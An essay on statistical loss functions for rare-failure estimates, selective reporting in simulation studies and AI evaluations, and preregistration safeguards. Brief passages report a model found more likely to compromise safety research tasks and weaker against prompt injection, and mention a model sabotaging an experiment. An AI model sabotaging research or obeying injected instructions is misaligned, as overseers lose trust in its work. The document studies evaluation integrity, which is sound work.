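To rank estimators, researchers need a loss, a formula that turns each error into a penalty. Relative squared error, (estimate/truth − 1)², works badly for rare events. An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 81, while an estimate of zero gets a penalty of only 1. An estimator that always returns zero would therefore rank above one that is always three times too high. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale gives the same penalty to estimates ten times too high and ten times too low, but an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero.

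Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true rate r and an estimate e, it is:

loss = r^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − r)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = r to t = e

The integral adds up the distance from the truth on the way from r to e, giving more weight to steps closer to zero. The factor in front makes the penalty for an error of a given ratio about the same for common and rare events. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. For a single event, the loss is a proper scoring rule, so researchers minimise their expected penalty by reporting their honest expectation.

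The setting α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε close to zero, the penalties are:

| Error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

Suppose one estimator is exactly right for nine events out of ten but 1,000 times too low for the tenth, and another is always 100 times too high. The first has the lower average loss at α = 1.5 (5.9 against 16), but the second has the lower average loss at α = 2 (3.6 against 99).

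The ranking of methods also depended on α in the experiments. For the one-layer model, splitting had an average loss of 17 at α = 1.5, compared with 67 for a rival method that tends to overestimate. At α = 2, splitting had a loss of 670 and the rival 8. The ranking also reversed for the other two models, although the methods nearly tied on the two-layer model at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu recommend 1.5 for neutral comparisons and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks. Both recommendations are sensible, but a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the results can usually choose which method ranks first.

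Yang and colleagues use a different measure, the logarithmic error that 95% of estimates stay within. They chose it because a few enormous overestimates can dominate the relative squared error, and a study with only 100 repetitions may not include any of them. An unstable estimator can then look better than a stable one. But their measure leaves out the worst 5% of estimates, so two estimators can score the same even if one is occasionally off by a factor of a million.

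### What a plan should fix

In a real safety test, the true failure rate is unknown, and the researchers' choices directly affect the rate they publish. They can change the proposal, the score that measures closeness to failure, the number of levels or the grouping, and rerun the estimator each time. Reporting the lowest result would be badly misleading even if every version is unbiased. In the toxic story test, for example, 91% of the runs with random grouping gave an estimate of exactly zero.

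Stopping when the estimate looks stable is also risky. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful answer, the estimate would settle at half the true rate and usually stay there for tens of thousands of samples. A plan should therefore fix the number of samples in advance and require researchers to report every estimate, including zeros.

Most of these methods need some tuning, which researchers can do on separate material. Parulekar and Liu developed their method on four types of input and finalised it before running it on four others, although their headline averages cover all eight. They also tuned it on events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which direct sampling can estimate. A developer could do the same by tuning the estimator on milder failures of the same model, checking it against direct sampling, and then freezing it. An estimator that gets the milder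 failures wrong should not be used on much rarer ones, though getting them right doesn't prove that it will work there.

The final estimate should come from fresh samples, with the definition of failure, the prompts, the model version and the judge fixed. Researchers should also state in the plan how they will calculate the upper limit, since a release decision may depend on it. If the study compares estimators, they should set the loss in the plan, including α and ε, according to how harmful it would be to underestimate the risk.

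Two checks take little enough effort to include in any plan. First, people can read the harmful answers with the largest weights, because a few of them may account for most of the estimate and a judge's mistake on one of those would distort it most. Second, researchers can compare the estimate with the direct runs they already have. If the estimated rate is one in a million but 10,000 ordinary runs contain two failures, the estimate is almost certainly wrong.

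## How selective reporting works when simulations are cheap

Researchers who estimate rare failures can rerun an estimator with other settings and publish the result they like best. They can do the same with nearly every other choice in a simulated test, from the synthetic user to the rule for crashed runs. The argument that this biases published results has five steps:

1. A researcher can defend many different specifications (complete sets of design and analysis choices) for the same study.
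2. Trying another specification costs little.
3. Different specifications give different results.
4. Readers see only the specifications that the researcher reports.
5. The reported result is therefore biased towards what the researcher wanted.

The conclusion also holds only if the researcher decides what to report after seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 specifications and publishes one at random also leaves 19 unreported, but introduces no bias.

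### The lowest of twenty results

Suppose a developer writes 20 sets of scenarios and runs a system 200 times on each. The runs are independent and the true failure rate is 5% on every set, so each set produces ten failures on average, but the count varies by chance. If the developer reports only the set with the fewest failures, the published rate will average about 2.4%, less than half the true rate.

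To calculate this, let F(k) be the probability that one set produces at most k failures, from the binomial distribution. The lowest of the 20 results is above k only if all 20 are, which has a probability of (1 − F(k))²⁰. Adding these probabilities up gives the expected number of failures in the lowest set:

E(lowest) = Σ (1 − F(k))²⁰ ≈ 4.7, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Dividing 4.7 by 200 gives 2.4%. A similar calculation for the highest set gives 16.1 failures, or 8.1%.

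| Sets tried | Lowest rate, on average | Highest rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 9.2% |

Most of the distortion comes from the first few attempts, so a researcher doesn't need to search for long to mislead people.

A researcher or campaigner who picks the highest result misleads readers just as much as a developer who picks the lowest. One company may want a high score on a coding benchmark and a low score on a test of whether its model could help someone build a weapon. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies don't try hard enough to bring out their models' dangerous capabilities, and share too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters. Too little effort would lower the scores even if companies reported every run.

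Confidence intervals do little to reveal this selection, because they account for chance within one set but not for the choice among 20. A standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) lies entirely below the true rate about 1% of the time for a single set, but about 17% of the time for the lowest of 20 sets. For the highest of 20, the interval lies entirely above the true rate about 38% of the time.

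More runs reduce the part of the bias that comes from chance. With 2,000 runs per set, the lowest of the 20 results averages 4.1%. But real scenario sets also differ in their true failure rates, and more runs don't change that. Roughly:

lowest rate ≈ p − c × √(σ² + p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the average true rate, σ is the standard deviation of the true rates across sets, and n is the number of runs per set. The factor c is 1.16 for five sets, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. If σ is two percentage points, the lowest of 20 results will be around 1.2% even with 2,000 runs per set.

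### 2,430 ways to test for anchoring

Vaccaro ran an experiment to show how much results can vary between specifications. It concerned anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested whether language models do this too, and crossed six choices:

- nine models from three families
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither)
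- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five questions
- two rules for outliers

This makes 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect, positive if estimates move towards it, and negative if they move away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report that language models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or shift their estimates away from the anchor.

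A robustness check doesn't necessarily rule out selective reporting. As Vaccaro points out, a paper could report consistent anchoring in three models from different families, and readers would find this convincing. But there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine, and most of them might give a different result.

The experiment supports the third step of the argument well, but it probably exaggerates how much freedom a careful researcher has. Each specification uses a single question, whereas most researchers would average over several, which narrows the spread of results. Near and distant anchors are also different conditions rather than alternative measures of the same effect. If the estimand is the average effect over all nine models and all five questions, a result for one model and one question does not estimate it. The number of defensible specifications therefore depends on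 how precisely the researcher has defined the estimand. Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

Safety results also vary between specifications, such as the choice of judge or the number of times each prompt is sampled. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares three commercial systems with six small open models. According to two of the judges, all three commercial systems gave unsafe answers less often than every open model those judges scored. But according to the judge that comes with SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of requests and the commercial systems with 17.0% to 23.2%. A researcher could therefore choose which judge to report based on whether they wanted to criticise or defend open models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps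 in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that sampling each prompt more often changed the ranking of models.

The second step, that another attempt takes little time or money, is true of only some tests. Vaccaro compares three kinds of research. Experiments on people leave many choices open, but each new version requires recruitment, payment and ethical review. Traditional machine learning benchmarks are quick and cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and metrics leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are quick and cheap to rerun and also leave many choices open. This is clearly true of short conversations, but less so when an agent works for hours on each task or people have to read the transcripts.

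Even when a test is expensive to run, the researcher can reanalyse the finished transcripts at almost no cost by excluding different runs or choosing another summary statistic. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) describes a case from drug discovery in which a method that uses the three-dimensional shape of molecules seemed to beat its rivals. The advantage disappeared when the researchers normalised the scores and reported the mean alongside the median.

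### An invented method that wins

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, show how a few such choices can make a useless statistical method look good. They invented the method, AINET, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will develop a disease, from many variables. An established method, the elastic net, does this with a regression that shrinks the influence of the variables so that noise affects the predictions less. AINET first uses another algorithm, a random forest, to estimate how important each variable is, and then shrinks the influence of the important ones less. The researchers expected no advantage over the elastic net on the data they planned to simulate, although the idea sounds reasonable.

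They wrote and registered a protocol, organized under the ADEMP headings, for comparing AINET with logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net (which also shrinks some variables more than others) and random forests. They varied the sample size, the number of variables, the correlation between variables and how common the outcome was, which left 128 scenarios after they removed unreasonable combinations. The main performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. To get a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.0001, they calculated from a pilot run that they needed 2,000 repetitions per scenario, each with 10,000 test cases.

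In the registered simulation, AINET did virtually the same as the elastic net and no better than logistic regression. In the representative conditions that the paper plots, the only competitor it beat throughout was the adaptive elastic net. The researchers then made three changes, one after another:

| Change | What readers would then see |
|---|---|
| They added a non-linear effect and made many variables irrelevant | AINET is better than its competitors in some conditions and no worse in others, but has little or no advantage over the elastic net |
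| They removed the elastic net from the comparison | AINET no longer has a rival that does equally well throughout, though it still fails to win in some conditions |
| They reported only conditions with few events per variable (few patients with the disease for each variable in the model) | AINET looks better than well-established methods |

Only the first change altered scores; the other two removed inconvenient ones. Both removals were easy to justify. The remaining competitors still included one method less flexible than AINET, one more flexible and one about equally flexible, so leaving out the elastic net could seem sensible. The researchers could report fewer conditions because journal editors want short papers, and they could say afterwards that they had designed AINET for data with many variables and few patients.

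Each statement in the resulting paper could be true, since AINET does beat logistic regression on some of the altered data. But the paper would still mislead readers by omitting that the elastic net does about as well, and that AINET showed no such advantage on the data the researchers had considered realistic beforehand.

This was a deliberate demonstration, so it shows what selective reporting can achieve, not how often it happens. Pawel, Kook and Reeve think that researchers rarely act with malicious intent, but that people interpret ambiguous information in their own favour and are good at finding justifications.

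They list 20 questionable practices: seven in the design of a simulation study, eight in its execution and five in its reporting. The design problems are mostly omissions, such as leaving the aim, the estimand or the treatment of missing results vague, which makes the later changes possible. Several of the other practices have close counterparts in AI testing. A developer can spend weeks on the prompt for its own model and test a rival's model with a generic one, just as a statistician can tune a favoured method and leave its competitors at their default settings. A statistician can also switch from the planned performance measure to one on which the favoured method does better, and a safety researcher can do the same by switching from failures per run to the worst scenario.

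Researchers can also choose the number of runs to get the result they want. If there is no real difference, a researcher who tests for one after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, will still find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. When runs are few, a statistician can try several random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) until the favoured method comes out ahead. In an AI test with 20 runs per scenario, the equivalent is to run the batch again and leave the first one out of the report.

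Peer reviewers can catch some selective reporting. They may notice that a paper on AINET leaves out the elastic net and ask for it. But as Pawel, Kook and Reeve point out, a reviewer can't know that the researchers switched performance measures unless there is an earlier plan to compare the paper with.

### What readers can check

The fourth step of the argument is that readers see only what the researcher reports. The review of 100 psychology articles by Siepe and colleagues gives an idea of how little that can be. As mentioned earlier, few articles justified the number of runs or reported any uncertainty. Other information was often missing too:

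| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Calculated the number of runs needed | 3% |
| Reported whether the methods had converged | 19% |
| Made its code available | 36% |
| Described the computing environment in full | 2% |

Articles reported the data-generating mechanism better, and 95% stated the values used. But researchers had specified these values themselves in 83% of the studies and based them directly on estimates from real data in 15%. The number of conditions ranged from one to 6,000, with a median of 16. Readers usually could not tell whether the researchers had tried other conditions.

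The code was often missing even when researchers had promised it. Siepe and colleagues found dead links and code offered on request, and counted both as unavailable.

The review shows that selection would be easy and that readers would seldom notice it, but it doesn't prove that the researchers selected their results. Siepe and colleagues note that some may have chosen the number of runs sensibly without explaining how, and a researcher who never shares code may still report every condition.

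### Selection in AI evaluations

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Among private versions tested between January and March 2025, it identified 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

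To see what difference this could make, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. A company that entered the same model twice and kept the better score would have gained up to four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

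With that margin of error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. In one place, ten versions raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another, 20 versions raise it by about 50. Gains that large would require versions that differ in quality. Choosing the best of those is ordinary product development if the company releases the version it tested and gets a new score for it.

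*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, which would mean that no single model produced all the published scores.

LeCun's statement is direct evidence of selection. The evidence from Singh and colleagues is slightly weaker because they could count the private versions but couldn't see their final scores. Several of these researchers also work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Both cases concern how capable or popular a model is, not how safe it is.

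The main evidence on selective reporting of safety results comes from audits of system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. These audits mostly find opportunities for selective reporting. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% from the released information. For the rest, the usual problem was ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, or no access to the test material. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) covers 35 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, the effort spent getting the model to perform, though most reported something about it. System cards disclosed the least, which the paper attributes to having to describe dozens of evaluations in a limited number of pages.

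Missing results are even harder to interpret. Of the 30 AI agents covered by the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. The developers may have had bad results, good results that they didn't publish, or no results at all. Sometimes the reason is harmless. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come without scores on the older tests MMLU and MATH-500. The best models now do so well on them that the scores hardly distinguish one model from another. But the paper adds that developers may leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

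Large developers publish a good deal about safety, including unflattering comparisons. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results and six compare them across versions. One xAI report corrects an error in an earlier one. The paper's main criticism is that nothing public links these results to the model customers use, which may change later.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an audit by the Norwegian research institute Simula, comes closer to finding a slanted report. It compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that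 the model reads. Simula notes comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's card includes the Mythos 5 results, but Simula criticises it for giving them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. This is slanted emphasis rather than selective reporting, because a patient reader can find the bad results.

None of these audits found a developer running a safety test several times and publishing only the lowest failure rate. But the audits rely on published documents, where a discarded run would not appear, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers don't do this.

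### Whether sharing the code is enough

Many machine learning researchers already publish their code, which lets anyone who doubts a result run the test again. Because this is much easier than repeating an experiment on people, published code might seem to make other safeguards unnecessary.

Vaccaro replies that shared code lets others reproduce only the version the researcher chose, and doesn't show the prompts, models, settings and scoring rules the researcher tried and dropped. If Pawel, Kook and Reeve had published only the final version of their simulation, anyone could have run the code without errors and found that AINET won every time.

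Code does protect against one kind of selection better than this reply suggests. If a developer reports the lowest of 20 results and all the sets have the same true failure rate, a reader who reruns the published set with fresh random draws will get about ten failures, not the four or five in the report. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance in one rerun of 200, but several thousand runs would show whether the reported rate was too low. The rerun needs a new random seed, because statisticians often publish the seed with their code, and reusing it reproduces the original result exactly.

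If the sets really differ, rerunning the code will confirm the low rate, because the developer chose an easy set rather than a lucky result. A reader could discover this only by writing other scenarios or trying other judges. Shared code makes that easier, but as Vaccaro notes, reviewers have deadlines and other researchers have to pay for every run, so the checking often doesn't happen. The original researchers already know what they tried and can report it with much less effort.

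*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), a set of experiments on whether Claude Opus 5 adopts false claims, gives an example of such a disclosure. An appendix lists 20 records, including pilot runs, abandoned runs and technical failures. For each run, it gives the number of requests and whether the run counted towards the main results. Some of the extra runs strengthen the paper's main finding and others weaken it. The researchers also searched their experiment folders automatically for any sign of contact with the model's provider, so the list doesn't depend only on their memory. Such a search can still miss runs that someone deleted or made on another computer.

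## Preregistering data that can be generated again at will

A list of abandoned runs, like the one from the Claude Opus 5 experiments, helps only if it is complete, and readers usually have to trust that it is. Preregistration is supposed to require less trust. In a drug trial, the plan comes before the data because the patients haven't taken the drug yet, and nobody can secretly treat 500 people to find out which plan will succeed.

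Simulations have no such barrier. A developer can run a safety test, change the scenarios until the system passes, register the final version, and then run it again. The registry's time stamp will still correctly show that the plan is older than the published data.

Mazor, Mazor and Mukamel (2018), in *A novel tool for time-locking study plans to results*, distinguish time-stamping, which proves that a plan existed on a certain date, from time-locking, which proves that the plan came before the data. A registry provides only a time stamp. Time-locking can prove that a simulation's published runs came after the plan, but readers also want to know that no earlier runs shaped the plan. That mostly can't be proved, though some safeguards make earlier runs less useful.

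### Safeguards against registering after the fact

In *ADEMP-PreReg Template for Simulation Studies*, Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the date of registration is hard to verify when researchers can always generate the data again. One of their suggestions is to take the random seed from a future public event, such as a lottery draw. The researcher names the draw in the registered plan and has to use the resulting number, which prevents them from trying many seeds and publishing the most favorable result.

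A new seed does not help if the researcher has already tuned the design over many seeds. Like a rerun of published code, it can show that a result was lucky, but not that the scenarios were easy. In the earlier example of 20 scenario sets that really differ, the set with the lowest result gave about 1.2%, and rerunning it with the lottery's seed would still give about 1.4%. The invented method AINET would also have kept its advantage under a new seed.

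Researchers often can't set a seed for a hosted language model, but they can still use the random draw to pick 100 scenarios from a registered pool of 1,000, or to assign personalities to the synthetic users. The developer then can't prepare for those 100 scenarios in particular, but can still find out the pool's average failure rate beforehand, and the rate in a random sample won't be far from it.

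Mazor and colleagues derive the random seed from the plan. The researcher puts the plan and the experiment's code in a folder and uses the folder's hash as the seed for everything random in the experiment. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check that the data fit the resulting order of events. In their brain-scanning demonstration, the hash determined when a volunteer moved the left or right hand, and the recorded brain activity matched that order. When they added a few characters to one file in the folder, the recomputed order no longer matched the data.

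Deriving the random seed from the plan works well for brain scans because each scan takes time and money. In a simulation, a researcher who dislikes the result can add a space to the plan, get a new seed and run everything again within minutes. A lottery draw is therefore a better source of randomness for simulations, since nobody can repeat it. Mazor and colleagues concede that their method doesn't stop researchers from repeating a study and reporting only the successful attempt. As a partial remedy, they suggest letting each participant's data determine the randomisation for the next participant. In an AI test, the hash of each transcript could determine the next scenario. Removing an embarrassing transcript would then break the chain, though a researcher could still discard the whole chain and start again. Chaining runs would also be slow because they could no longer take place in parallel,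 so chaining batches of runs would be a reasonable compromise.

The template also suggests generating data from a real dataset that the researchers open only after registration. A developer who replays past conversations could similarly register a plan in March to replay conversations from April. The developer couldn't tune the test to April's conversations before registering because they wouldn't have happened yet, although they would probably resemble March's.

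Another suggestion is to run the simulation on a server that records the time of each run. The records would include early runs on that server but not runs on another computer. Outside researchers who test a hosted model leave a record with its provider, unless they use a second account. A developer testing its own model usually controls the records too, so those records provide little assurance unless an auditor can inspect them.

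Sealed scenarios offer stronger protection because they prevent the developer from picking easy scenarios or training the system on them. An independent body writes the scenarios and publishes only their hash. The developer then registers the plan and freezes the system, and the independent body runs the test. Readers must still trust the independent body, which may have its own reasons to want a high or low failure rate, so it should register its plan as well. A sealed set also becomes less useful once it has been used, because if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can read the scenarios as soon as the test starts.

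Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose pilot runs by stating how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they used during development and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. They must also attest that data collection hasn't begun. Trying 15 prompts before settling on one is often good practice, but readers should know about it, because the researcher may have kept the prompt that gave the expected answer. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can still lie, but they would have to make a false statement instead of just leaving out the pilot runs, which is riskier, especially if they must also share raw outputs.

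In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan before the research (stage 1) and the full manuscript afterwards (stage 2), as *Registered Reports Guidelines* explains. Some journals commit at stage 1 to publish whatever the results. Reviewers can also demand changes, which Mazor and colleagues give as the reason authors are unlikely to submit a plan for data they already have.

Those changes matter even more for simulations. If a developer has spent a week finding easy scenarios and a reviewer then asks for 40 harder ones, much of the tuning is wasted. *Adopt Registered Reports at Psychological Methods*, a petition to a journal that publishes many simulation studies, argues that the format would also change what researchers propose, because including the strongest competing methods and the broadest conditions would improve their chances at stage 1. The main drawback is time, since a developer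 about to release a model will rarely wait for a journal. A small panel of outside reviewers with a one-week deadline could provide much of the same scrutiny.

### Which studies gain the most

Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* that preregistration mainly reduces readers' uncertainty about which conditions the researchers considered and why. Readers can then judge whether the results support the conclusions. Preregistration can serve this purpose even if nobody can prove that the simulation plan came first.

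Preregistration can still serve this purpose after some pilot runs. Suppose a plan lists 12 scenarios, gives the reason for each and discloses that the researchers had already tried five of them. The plan is not purely a prediction, but if the paper reports only eight scenarios, a reader can ask about the other four.

According to Siepe and colleagues, how much registration helps depends on the study's aims and on how mature the methods are. Late-phase studies, which investigate established methods, tend to gain more than early-phase studies of newly proposed ones. COS's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template* gives two reasons. In later work, researchers already know the relevant data-generating mechanisms, competing methods and evaluation standards, and other people may follow their recommendations. An early study that only tests whether an idea is feasible may not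 need registration at all.

Exploratory red-teaming, in which people search for ways to make a system fail, is early-phase work. A plan that fixed the scenarios would defeat the purpose, because the searchers don't know what they will find. A genuine failure counts even if no plan was registered. Registering the planned search effort is still useful, because finding no failures means little if the search lasted only an afternoon.

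Problems arise when researchers treat a search as a measurement. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns about "hypothesizing after results are known", or HARKing, in which a researcher presents an idea that came from the data as though it preceded them. A red-teamer who finds one model sabotaging an experiment, and then reports a test of whether that model sabotages more than others, is doing much the same. It is better to register after the search and before the comparison, with fresh scenarios that the searchers did not develop against any of the models.

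Release tests resemble late-phase work in that the developer knows the system, the behaviour and the acceptable limit, and has an obvious interest in the result. If the scenarios and the judge have been in use for several releases, the developer has little excuse for not registering the test. But many release tests are new. A developer may invent a test for a danger that the previous model was too weak to pose, then use it a few weeks later to justify a release. Such a test is as immature as an early-phase study but has the consequences of a late-phase one. The developer can't sensibly fix every detail in advance, but can register the limit and the rule for a failed test before the first run, then freeze the rest after a disclosed pilot.

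Planning is useful even if nobody suspects the researcher of misconduct. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025) recommends simulating fake data before a study, which forces researchers to spell out a full model of what they think is happening. For a safety test, this could mean writing a program that invents results for 50 scenarios, first with an average failure rate of 3% and then with 7%. The researchers would then learn whether their planned analysis can tell the two apart before paying for any runs.

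### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a protocol that restores the missing barrier for researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to classify texts. These researchers can p-hack by trying different prompts and settings until the result is statistically significant. The protocol has them develop their procedure on current models and register it, along with rules for which future models are eligible. They then run it on the first eligible model released after registration. Nobody outside the company developing that model can have tuned the procedure to it.

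The rules must be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting thresholds such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also specify what happens if a new family appears.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read 100 peer reviews and labelled each as written by a human or an AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI-written reviews was 0%. In the second, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair from one person on consecutive days, and decided which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change what these people ate, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want to show that many reviews were AI-written,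 or that a diet programme worked.

Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on each task. Some changed the wording, for example by suggesting that polished language is a sign of AI or that people might choose healthier food on the second day. Others added worked examples, changed how randomly the model picks its words, or submitted ten items at once. A configuration counted as a hack if it led the model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to pick the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

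The study covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each hack, the researchers checked whether the same configuration also produced a hack on the next model released. The configuration produced no hack on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

They also followed their own protocol. On March 25, 2026, after testing 14 models, they registered the configurations, thresholds and eligibility rules. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacks on GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models because it had come out only shortly before. Using it as the starting point did not inflate the failure rate, since all five hacks would have failed starting from GPT-5.3, which was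 on the list.

The protocol stopped at least 60% of hacks even when a researcher strategically registered the configuration with the most extreme result so far, or the one that had worked most often. It also seems to preserve real findings. When the researchers built a true effect into the diaries by resampling them, the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days between releases.

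### How many hacks would have failed by chance

A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. If each diary result were no more than 100 coin tosses, a configuration that crossed the threshold on one model would have a 31% chance of crossing it on the next. Even without the protocol, about 69% of the "hacks" would then fail by chance, or about 30 of the 44, compared with the 32 that actually failed.

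The coin is only a rough approximation. Every language model saw the same 100 pairs, and the second day was truly lower in 49 of them, so a perfectly accurate model would score 49% every time and never cross the threshold. A better comparison uses the full results, in which 44 of the 184 valid diary results (24%) crossed the threshold. If the next model's result were independent of the previous one's, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over.

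| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Results that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 74% | 73% |
| Expected if successive results were unrelated | 88% | 76% |

The diary figure is about what chance alone would produce. In the registered run, five of the six diary hacks failed, and six coin tosses would do at least as well 40% of the time.

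Two configurations give another hint that many diary hacks were noise. Both used the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word. One also restricted the model to its most likely words, which should make no difference at that temperature. Yet the hacks carried over in five of seven cases with the restriction and in none of five without it.

Thomas and colleagues chose the 53% threshold to make small shifts detectable with 100 pairs. They note that a conventional significance test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither carried over. Two results are too few to estimate how often results at that level carry over.

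The reviews are more informative because a model has to mislabel human writing to produce a hack. Hacks on the reviews carried over from one model to another in 26% of cases, about twice the rate expected if the models' results were unrelated. This suggests that some configurations produce hacks with more than one model, and the protocol stops many of these hacks but not all.

Knowing why a false result disappeared helps in choosing a safeguard. If most hacks are lucky results, testing the same model on 100 fresh diaries would also remove them, without waiting for a new model. Thomas and colleagues used the same model on resampled diaries as their baseline for real effects. Making that comparison for hacks, with diaries the researcher had never used, would show how much changing the model adds.

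Committing to a configuration matters even when the model is released after registration. Four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that produced a hack. For those four, a researcher who waited for the new model but had not committed to a configuration could have searched again and found one that produced a hack.

### When the question is about one named model

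A safety test usually evaluates a particular system, so another company's next model can't be substituted for it. The protocol can still be used for the models that serve as judge or synthetic user. Researchers could register that the first eligible judge model released after a certain date will score the transcripts, or that the first eligible new model will play the synthetic user. The tested system stays the same, but nobody can pick a lenient judge in advance. Researchers would still need to check the new judge against human labels, and the plan should state how many errors would disqualify it.

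Outside researchers can apply the protocol to the tested system as well, by registering a test for a named developer's next flagship model and running it on the day of release. This works only if they have had no early access to the model.

The developer's own staff can register while the model is still in training, before the final checkpoint (the saved version that the company intends to release) exists and so before they could have tested it. They would fix the scenarios, the judge, the number of runs and the limit, then test the final checkpoint once and publish a hash of its weights with the result.

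They can, however, run it on yesterday's checkpoint, which may behave almost identically. Successive models from one company can share a weakness for a long time. In the review task, a prompt that praised AI detection as promising and gave rules for unclear cases produced a hack on every OpenAI model tested from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and failed only on GPT-5.5. A researcher who had registered that prompt for the next OpenAI model would have succeeded four times out of five. Two checkpoints a few days apart are probably much more alike than that, so this kind of registration is weaker evidence than following the protocol with a new model from another company.

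Even after registering a test, developers can adjust the model to suit it. If they register public scenarios in the middle of training, they have time to train on those scenarios. Sealed scenarios prevent this. Developers can also choose which checkpoint to call final, and testing eight similar checkpoints gives them about as many chances of a lucky pass as testing one system eight times. The plan should therefore require developers to report on every candidate they test and to use a fresh set of scenarios after each failed attempt.

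### Objections to registering simulations

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that preregistration makes sense for expensive experiments, but that its benefit is hard to see when "it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro quotes this objection and replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because they also make it easy to search for a result. Reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, yet registries for such reviews, like PROSPERO, now have wide support.

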